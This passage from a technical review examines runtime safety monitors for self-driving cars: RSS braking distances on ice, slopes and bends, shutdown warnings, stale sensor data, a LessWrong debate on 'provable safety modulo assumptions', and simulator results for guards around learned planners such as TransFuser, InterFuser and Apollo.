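The proofs also rely on the braking distance B(v), which depends on the road. Koopman and colleagues explain how the friction coefficient μ, a measure of the grip between tyres and road, limits braking. A slope reduces the force pressing the tyres onto the road, and gravity pulls the car downhill. Together, these effects limit deceleration on a downhill slope with angle θ to

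g(μ cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives the resulting stopping distances from 20 m/s for three illustrative values of μ.

| Road surface | Flat | 5% downhill | 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, μ = 0.7 | 29 m | 31 m | 34 m |
| Wet, μ = 0.4 | 51 m | 58 m | 68 m |
| Icy, μ = 0.1 | 204 m | 408 m | Does not stop |

On a dry road, the slope adds a few metres to the stopping distance. On ice, a 10 per cent slope uses up all the available grip, so no following distance would let the car stop on the hill.

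A car also cannot brake as hard on a bend, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, turning requires a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². On the dry road in the table, this leaves about 5.6 m/s² for braking, instead of 6.9. On the wet road, the car cannot stay on the bend at this speed even without braking.

Other causes of weaker braking are harder to anticipate. Brakes can overheat or get wet, and two cars on the same road can have different grip if one follows a cleared tyre track and the other drives on the ice beside it. Koopman and colleagues also mention a road made slippery by a spilled load of slime eels. A ModelPlex monitor could detect that the car is slowing less than its model allows, but only after braking has begun.

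Using one worst-case distance everywhere would be safe but impractical. For two cars at 25 m/s, the RSS distance is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The car selects a domain using its sensors, maps and weather data, and it could also test its brakes from time to time. This keeps the proof for each domain simple, but the car may still select the wrong domain.

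The induction can also break when conditions change. A car at 20 m/s with 45 metres of clear road is safe on the dry surface in the table, but it needs 204 metres if the road turns to flat ice. The car must have the clear distance required on ice before it reaches the ice. It could do this, as the paper suggests, by slowing down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather. The researchers left the mathematics of changing domains to later work.

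### A warning before the brakes fail

Some cars have protection mechanisms that shut down important systems. For example, an electric car's battery management system may disconnect the motor when a cell's voltage gets too high. Hoffmann and colleagues extend RSS to cases where such a shutdown could also disable braking or steering. Their method needs a warning time T, which comes either from the mechanism itself or from a program that predicts when a reading will cross its limit.

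The ordinary proper response from speed v takes v/b_r seconds. If the car has a warning of only T seconds before it loses its brakes, and T is shorter than v/b_r, it must brake harder, at v/T, to stop in time. At 15 m/s with b_r = 4 m/s², the ordinary response takes 3.75 seconds, so a warning of 2.5 seconds requires braking at 6 m/s². A warning of 1.5 seconds requires 10 m/s², which exceeds the 8 m/s² that the car behind allows for in the earlier examples, so the car would need an evasive manoeuvre instead.

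A car that is still at a safe distance may also have to brake early, because the car ahead could start braking at any moment. In the same example, suppose the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a response time of half a second. It would then be travelling at 16 m/s and need another 2 seconds to stop, braking at 8 m/s². If the warning time is less than 2.5 seconds, the car cannot wait to see whether the car ahead will brake.

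The safety proof adds these rules to the original RSS induction. A car that expects a shutdown recalculates its safe distances based on its reduced abilities, so it may treat a situation as dangerous before its neighbours do. It then starts its proper response early, and the rest of the argument follows the original proof. The theorem still requires every car on the road to respond properly.

The paper's conclusion that there are no collisions even if a shutdown occurs is too strong. When the required braking exceeds the limit, the method depends on an evasive manoeuvre that may not exist, and the paper acknowledges that some crashes are then unavoidable. The theorem needs the extra condition that the warning comes early enough. Braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within a one-second warning only if it is travelling at 29 km/h or less.

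Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with a battery fault predicted one second ahead. With ordinary RSS, the car began to overtake, lost power and stopped outside its lane. With the extension, it braked as soon as the warning came and stopped in its lane before the shutdown. But the simulated shutdown locked the wheels, so the test did not show what happens when a moving car loses its brakes.

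In another simulation, the warning came two seconds into an overtaking manoeuvre, when the car was in the oncoming lane. It and the oncoming car both stopped without colliding. At the stated acceleration, the overtaking car would have been travelling at about 17 m/s, so stopping within the one-second warning would require a deceleration of about 17 m/s². The car must either have braked unrealistically hard or still been moving when the second ended.

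### Late plans and old data

The effect of a late plan on the proof depends on the monitor's design. In Pek and Althoff's method, a missing plan is harmless because the vehicle still has its last verified plan to fall back on. But the monitor itself must run on time, or the vehicle may pass the last point at which the fallback would have worked.

The time safeguard by Moller and colleagues checks in every cycle whether

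t − t_recv ≤ T_max,

where t is the current time, t_recv is when the last valid plan arrived and T_max is the longest permitted wait. If the wait is too long, the supervisor concludes that something has failed, whether in the planner, its software or the computer. The supervisor runs on separate hardware so that the same failure is less likely to stop it too.

The automotive processor was slower than a desktop computer on average but more predictable. In a comparison of 800 checks, the desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds but took up to 1.53 milliseconds, while the automotive processor never took more than 1.20 milliseconds. A proof about cycles of fixed length depends on a reliable upper limit for the time each check takes, so the automotive processor is the better choice.

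The researchers tested the safeguard on recorded plans with artificial gaps between them. It detected the gaps, but it had no fallback to activate, so for now it can only log warnings. Heavy load also sometimes slowed message delivery, which could make a plan late even if the planner had finished on time.

A plan can also arrive on time but rely on old data. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s may be 37 metres from a wall while its software uses a measurement from 0.3 seconds ago, when the gap was 43 metres. The earlier look-ahead check requires 42.8 metres, so the monitor lets the car accelerate, although it is already too late to stop. The time safeguard would not detect this because it measures when the plan arrived, not the age of its data.

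The system built by Hoffmann and colleagues checks that each position and speed used for RSS is no more than 100 milliseconds old, and starts a safety response if any is older. Engineers can therefore add the distance the car covers in 100 milliseconds to the safety margin, which is 2 metres at 20 m/s.

### Lawbreakers and unsafe starts

When another driver breaks a rule, the base case of the proof may fail because the ego vehicle is suddenly in a state where the invariant is false. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and another car at the same speed cuts in 15 metres ahead. With the values from the RSS example, the safe distance is 40.4 metres. The induction therefore has no safe state to start from, even though the ego vehicle did nothing wrong.

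When another car cuts in too close, the proper response can still restore a safe gap. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² immediately and the other car holds its speed, the gap is safe again after about 1.1 seconds, and the proof applies from then on. If the other car instead brakes at 8 m/s² straight after cutting in, the ego vehicle hits it at about 32 km/h. The same problem arises when someone switches on the monitor while the car is already too close to another, or when the sensors detect an obstacle late.

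The assumptions can be violated even when no driver is at fault. Koopman and colleagues point out that the car ahead can stop much faster than its brakes allow if a boulder falls in front of it, and that cars sometimes slide backwards down icy hills. A monitor can prepare for some unusual behaviour by changing its limits when the situation changes. In the paper's example, when a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow right down because a child may run after the ball. This reduces the number of surprises, but a child can also run into the street without any such warning.

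### The "modulo assumptions" debate

In 2024, commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed how much such proofs can promise. A post now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* used cars to defend "provably safe AI", the idea of giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. It builds up the argument in layers:

1. The car's computer runs a verified operating-system kernel. Proofs rule out faults such as deadlocks and put hard limits on computing times.
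2. Engineers establish how often the sensors fail and add redundancy, as they do for other hardware.
3. RSS defines how to drive without causing accidents.
4. A neural network may drive the car, but simple verified code blocks any output that breaks those rules.

According to the author, this would give a car with a provable limit on its risk of causing an accident.

One commenter replied that RSS is far too simple to describe how to avoid accidents, because the road might be more slippery than the software estimates, the software might misread the road layout, or an obstruction might force the car off the marked road. The commenter also claimed that RSS does not mention pedestrians. When the author pointed out that the RSS paper covers them, the commenter objected that the paper assumes pedestrians follow rules they often break.

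The post originally said that if everyone followed the rules, cars would only "have" accidents when their sensors were wrong. After this exchange, the author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for events such as pedestrians jumping out, lightning and meteors. Another commenter doubted that "cause" is clear enough. If a car skids on ice, for example, the city might be partly responsible for not salting the road.

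Someone else expected the layer of verified code around the neural network either to restrict the car so much that it could not drive well or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author thought the problem was solvable, because following distances, lane changes and right of way require only fairly simple checks. Experiments with Perception Simplex support part of the objection, since the car completed only one route in ten when the obstacle was beside its lane.

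Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, raised a more fundamental problem and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Safety engineering works well for known hazards, he wrote, but a car also meets things its designers did not anticipate. To act cautiously, its software would have to detect that these things are unfamiliar. Methods for this depend on an internal representation that separates familiar things from unfamiliar ones, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee such a representation. The software would also have to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport.

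He added that safety needs continuous maintenance after deployment, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to it. The author agreed with the general claim about open worlds but defended the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents. The author argued that code without technical vulnerabilities is still worth having, even though an attacker can trick an employee into giving away a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proofs hold only if the stated assumptions do. He also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. The author liked the idea and renamed the post.

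Nothing in this debate refutes the conditional claim that, if the assumptions hold, a car that follows the rules will not cause the collisions the proof covers. Proof assistants have checked this claim for cars in a single lane. When the assumptions fail, wrong sensor readings can make such a car cause an accident, but so can ice, failing brakes and late data. The post also treats estimating reliability as a largely solved problem, which is reasonable for hardware with known failure rates, but a learned detector's error rate depends on what it encounters.

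Dietterich is right that no proof can make a car safe under all circumstances, but his argument is weaker for stationary obstacles than for moving ones. If a car's detector treats every solid object as an obstacle, the car can brake for a kangaroo standing in the road without recognising what it is. If the kangaroo is moving, the monitor also needs a limit on how fast the animal might enter the lane, and someone has to choose that limit without knowing every animal or vehicle the car will meet.

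His measure of progress suits Hoffmann and colleagues' extension of RSS, which replaces the assumption that brakes never fail with the weaker one that a warning comes early enough. It suits Synergistic Simplex less well, because that design needs an additional assumption about lane estimates. But the car completed seven routes with that design instead of one, which is probably progress from a passenger's point of view.

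## Monitors tested around learned planners

A monitor that stops the car whenever something is uncertain prevents most collisions, but the car never reaches its destination. Researchers who test monitors around working planners therefore measure both how many collisions the monitor prevents and how much it reduces the car's progress. Nearly all of these tests are in simulators, usually without a proof that covers the test conditions.

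### Five rules around a frozen network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues put a monitor around TransFuser v6, a neural network that drives using cameras, lidar and radar. They left the network's weights unchanged. Their "guard" acts on the final command, which consists of a steering value and a number u that runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Because throttle and brake share one scale, a rule can demand braking by setting an upper limit on u below zero. The guard has five rules:

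1. **Obstacles.** If an obstacle lies in a corridor around the planned path and isn't clearly pulling away, the guard blocks the throttle. It brakes if the gap becomes shorter than a stopping distance based on RSS.
2. **Speed limit.** Above the limit, the guard reduces the throttle and, if necessary, brakes gently.
3. **Red lights.** The guard brakes for a red light when the remaining distance requires it.
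4. **Pedestrians.** It slows the car early if someone is in the area ahead or about to enter it.
5. **Steering.** The permitted steering range shrinks with the square of the speed, down to a fixed minimum, so that the car doesn't lose its grip in a fast turn.

The guard then carries out the permitted command closest to the network's own. For a red light at distance d, with assumed braking b, it first works out the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2bd). The limit on u is

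(√(2bd) − v)/c,

cut off at −1 and 1, where c is a constant that sets how strongly the guard reacts. Suppose the light is 20 metres away, b is 5 m/s² and c is 5 m/s. The car could stop from 14.1 m/s. At 10 m/s the guard allows 83 per cent throttle, and at 16 m/s it requires 37 per cent braking.

This formula does not preserve the invariant d ≥ B(v). At exactly 14.1 m/s the limit is zero, so the car may coast. A tenth of a second later it has 18.6 metres left and needs 20 to stop, but the guard requires only a tenth of full braking. The distance d includes a buffer, which may be enough to cover the shortfall. The paper calls the corrections "safe by construction" but does not support this with an induction over cycles.

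### What the guard can see

The guard takes most of its information from the network it is supposed to check. It uses the network's object detections, overhead map of the scene and planned waypoints. If the network misses a red light, the guard does not apply its red-light rule. Bansal and colleagues let a safety layer use a learned output only if it is separate from the obstacle detector, whereas this guard uses the detector itself.

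Radar gives the monitor some independence. One part of the obstacle rule treats any solid radar reflection on the path as an obstacle, without needing to identify it. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar check detected the wall.

But the guard uses the planned waypoints to decide which reflections are on the path. When the waypoints swing to one side, the guard also narrows the corridor, on the assumption that the network is steering around an obstacle. This avoids needless braking for parked cars, but if the network leaves too little room, the guard could ignore an obstacle that the car is about to hit.

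### Fewer collisions, more delay

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same rare hazard, but in one the objects look different or are arranged differently, so that the scene is unfamiliar to the network. They drove every route three times. The driving score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for every infraction.

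| | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, successful runs | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar scenes, driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Unfamiliar scenes, successful runs | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar scenes, driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent of runs, and collisions with pedestrians from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent. Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent, but with 300 runs that is a drop from 14 to 10, which could be chance. But the share of runs with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72 to 92 per cent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan a different route.

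On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios that the network handles well, the success rate fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent with the guard. So the guard helps most where the network drives badly, and on easy roads it mainly reduces progress. The figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, so differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of the change.

A rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator succeeded in 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar runs, so nearly all of the hazards were avoidable. The guard closed a little under half of the gap between the network and this planner.

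### Test cases with a safe way out

A collision that no driver could have avoided is poor evidence against a planner. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) built test cases in which the car always has a safe option. The tests use inequalities similar to those in the free-space proofs, which Sifakis also co-authored.

The researchers first measured how quickly each autopilot brakes and accelerates in CARLA. They then placed the ego vehicle where it could still stop before a junction or merging point. Another vehicle approached on the priority road at the speed limit, and a third stood still beyond the junction. At a merge, the ego vehicle can safely go first if the approaching vehicle is far enough away to satisfy the free-space method's clearance condition and there is room to stop behind the stationary vehicle. If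 either gap is too short, the ego vehicle can wait. The researchers varied both gaps around the critical values and ran each case five times because the simulator's sensor data can differ between runs. Every moving car used the autopilot under test, so any collision was that autopilot's fault.

Besides collisions, blockages and departures from the road or route, they checked four properties at crossings:

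- Two vehicles are never in the junction at once.
- The ego vehicle does not stop inside the junction.
- It does not enter on a red light.
- It is not still inside when a side road gets a green light.

Calculating what each car can do also avoids judging planners unfairly. The autopilot Transfuser never drives faster than 4 m/s, so it covers at most 20 metres during the yellow and all-red phases, which last five seconds together. Because the junction alone is 20 metres long, Transfuser is right to stop every time the light turns yellow.

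### How the four autopilots failed

The four autopilots did best at merging, although all of them had accidents there. None of them ever waited safely for the other car at yield signs. Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive were so cautious about changing lanes that they stayed put even when there was plenty of room. LMDrive, which uses a large language model, often turned right at junctions where its route went straight on, and sometimes drove onto the pavement.

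When researchers tested InterFuser and MILE with a traffic light that was red from the start, both drove through it. Both planners had seemed to handle traffic lights well before this. The critical test cases missed the failure because the light in them was always just turning yellow, which shows that a test suite focused on hard decisions can miss failures in easy ones.

Each autopilot also failed at least one test after passing a harder version of it. A monitor based on an inequality does not have this problem. If it lets the car go when the other vehicle is 20 metres away, it also lets the car go at 25 metres, provided nothing else has changed.

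Four conventional autopilots built from separate modules had failed about as often in earlier tests by the same group, but only the learned autopilots left the road or changed the route.

### The autopilot with a safety module

InterFuser is the only one of the four with a built-in monitor. Its safety module adjusts the speed of the network's trajectory by solving a small optimisation problem that accounts for nearby objects and where they might move.

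The module did not prevent dangerous decisions. In one set of merging tests, InterFuser approached at 4 m/s while the other car was 7.5 metres from the merging point. The researchers calculated that 4.2 metres would have been enough for InterFuser to go first. It pulled out but left the other car too little room to brake, and the other car hit it in 64 of the 65 runs with a free road ahead. At yield signs, InterFuser regularly entered the junction when another car was 5 to 20 metres away, so both cars were in it at once.

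Li and colleagues also ran the autopilots on four sets of longer routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark. InterFuser had the highest score on all four. On one set it scored 57.6, ahead of Transfuser with 49.1. But it ran out of time on 31 of 120 routes, compared with 7 for LMDrive, 3 for Transfuser and 1 for MILE. It tended to stop as soon as it detected a red light, well before the junction, and then needed several green phases to get through.

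The module may not be the cause of the high scores or the delays, because the four autopilots also have different networks and sensors. Separating these effects would require testing InterFuser with the module switched off. The collision counts also need careful interpretation, because the leaderboard penalises the ego vehicle even for collisions that others cause. In ordinary traffic, the simulator's own cars were at fault in 25 of 104 accidents.

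### Small race cars and a one-second horizon

Earlier experiments did compare the same planner with and without a monitor. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues used a Simplex design for one-tenth-scale race cars, mostly in simulation. In every cycle, the monitor computed all the positions the car could reach within one second under the planner's command. It assumed the other cars would keep their current speed and direction. If the car's reachable positions overlapped with an obstacle or with the predicted positions of another car, a simple controller took over and drove towards the largest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s.

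The researchers tested three planners at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles on the track. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other two were conventional programs. Each planner drove 60 one-minute runs without the monitor and 60 with it.

| Planner | Runs with a collision, no monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |
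| Program that follows the centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Program that steers for the largest gap | 6 | 10 |

The monitor helped the first two planners a great deal but made the third one worse. With the monitor, the third planner had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents. It had none in that setting without the monitor. The cause is unclear. One weakness of the design is that nobody had verified the controller that takes over, although the Simplex argument depends on it.

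Using a much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the slow controller then drove far more of the time. Allowing for every possible error was safe in theory, but it also reduced the neural network's time in control. The network drove 80 per cent of the time when the monitor had exact values for the car's position and physical properties. This fell to 38 per cent with an uncertainty of 45 per cent in the physical properties, and to less than 2 per cent when the car also had to estimate its position from sensor data.

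### Repairing plans that break traffic law

*REDriver* enforces Chinese traffic law in Apollo, a driving system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. It gives each plan a robustness score that measures how far the plan is from breaking a rule. For the rule "speed below 0.5 m/s", a planned speed of 0.3 m/s scores 0.2 and one of 2 m/s scores −1.5. If the score is at or below a threshold, *REDriver* finds the variable that would raise it fastest and changes that variable.

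Sun and colleagues tested it at three junctions where they knew Apollo tended to break the law on traffic lights. They drove through each junction 100 times for every threshold. The table gives the results for Apollo alone, the best threshold and a threshold of 1.0.

| Junction | Lawful runs, Apollo alone | Best threshold | Threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
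| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

At thresholds below 1.0, *REDriver* changed between 2.5 and 9 per cent of the plans. At 1.0, it changed 17 per cent at the first junction, 43 per cent at the second and 52 per cent at the third, and compliance with the law fell. Many good plans score exactly 1, so at that threshold *REDriver* repaired them unnecessarily.

The repairs also made some trips faster. At the first junction, the average time fell from 71 to 45 seconds, because Apollo had been stopping at green lights when it could have driven on. A rule can require a car to move as well as to stop, so a monitor does not always slow the car down. The gain was small at the T-junction, where heavy traffic often triggered Apollo's own stop command, which takes priority over the plan.

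The paper proves that a repair always raises the plan's score, but the proof does not cover how the controller carries out the repaired plan. In the paper's worked example, *REDriver* moves one planned position back by 7.7 metres and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. To follow the new positions, the car would have to average 1.7 m/s for two seconds and then 8.3 m/s for the next two, but the speeds listed in the plan stay between about 4 and 5.5 m/s. The controller therefore receives positions and speeds that conflict. The experiments measured compliance with traffic laws, not collisions, and assumed accurate sensor data.

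### Safe commands that ruin the trip

A safe command can still make the trip impossible to finish, for example by taking the car past its last exit. The progress theorem of Bozga and Sifakis does not rule this out, since it guarantees only that some vehicle will always move again soon. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) therefore checks each command against the goal of the trip as well as for collisions. The trip has required checkpoints, forbidden areas and limited fuel. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish the trip. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

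The new monitor was tested in a simple motorway simulator by deliberately corrupting the commands of a rule-based planner, in 108 runs per method. Compared with having no monitor, it raised the share of completed trips from 44 to 73 per cent and reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a forbidden area from 31 to 15 per cent.

They also adapted Simplex-Drive, a 2022 design by Chen, Sun and colleagues for learned driving controllers. This version completed 44 per cent of trips, the same as with no monitor, and never detected that a trip had become impossible. This was expected, because it checks only for physical danger and the corrupted commands mostly caused none. The result shows that checking for danger is different from checking whether a trip can still be completed, but it does not measure how well Simplex-Drive prevents collisions.

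A smaller test used a learned planner, a network trained by reinforcement learning to drive on a simulated motorway. In 36 runs per method, the planner completed 28 per cent of trips alone, 25 per cent with a collision-only Simplex monitor and 75 per cent with the new monitor.

Lengthening the monitor's horizon from one step to four cut fallback calls from about 17 per run to five and raised the share of trips the car completed from 52 to 72 per cent. Longer horizons brought almost no further improvement.

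In all 30 runs that failed with the new monitor, the fallback had taken over but could not prevent the failure, and in 24 of them the car also broke the limits for safe driving. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback is too weak. The underlying problem is that the monitor rejects a command without first checking that the fallback will work. Pek and Althoff's method, by contrast, accepts a new plan only if it comes with a verified fallback.

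### How often the monitors intervened

These studies count interventions differently and test in traffic of very different difficulty, so their figures give only a rough idea of the range.

| Monitor | How often it intervened | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | No rate given | Slow-driving infractions in 92% of runs, up from 72% |
| Musau and colleagues, neural network at 1.5 m/s | 62–81% of commands judged unsafe | Car limited to 0.3 m/s during interventions |
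| Sun and colleagues, thresholds below 1.0 | 2.5–9% of plans | Up to 26 seconds saved at one junction |
| Tsai and Hariri | About 5 times per run | 73% of trips completed, up from 44% |

A high intervention rate may only reflect a bad planner, which needs more correction. It is more useful to know how often a monitor rejects a command that was fine, but few studies measure this. Tsai and Hariri ran their monitor without any corrupted commands, and it rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of good ones, depending on the horizon. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six runs per horizon. In Pek and Althoff's recorded drive, more than half of the few rejections were unjustified.

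At ten commands per second, even a 1 per cent rate of unnecessary interventions means one every ten seconds on average. Passengers may not notice a brief reduction in throttle, but full braking endangers whoever is behind the car. Researchers would therefore need to report how hard and how long the car brakes, as well as how often.

### What zero collisions can show

The race car that followed the centre line had no collisions in 60 monitored runs. As with test miles, a clean record this short rules out only high collision rates, here above about 5 per cent per run.

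More simulation runs would improve the statistics but would not test the assumptions behind a proof, because the simulator's programmer decides how well the tyres grip, how accurate the sensors are and how other drivers behave. If the monitor assumes braking of 5 m/s² and the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s², the assumption is true in every run, even if a real, wet road allows only 4 m/s². Similarly, the simulated race cars received their opponents' positions and speeds directly, and those opponents were programmed to avoid collisions.

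Simulation is still useful for finding software errors, such as a check that finishes too late or a fallback that steers the wrong way. It can also show what happens when engineers deliberately break an assumption, as in the SFF simulator study with aggressive drivers. Finding out whether an assumption is true requires measurements on the road, such as testing the brakes on wet asphalt or recording how hard other drivers brake.

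The wider field relies on the same kind of evidence. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open problems in learned driving. They recommend reporting five kinds of evidence, none of which is a proof: how closely the planner matches recorded trajectories, how its plans score on recorded sensor data, how it drives in an interactive simulator, how it handles rare situations, and an analysis of its failures.

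Their survey also describes the benchmarks' limits. Comparing a planner's output with recorded trajectories cannot show whether it recovers from its own mistakes. In NAVSIM, which uses real sensor recordings, other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. In Bench2Drive they do, but only as CARLA's traffic simulation allows. They ask authors to state whether a safety wrapper was active during a test, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether a good score is due to the planner or its monitor.
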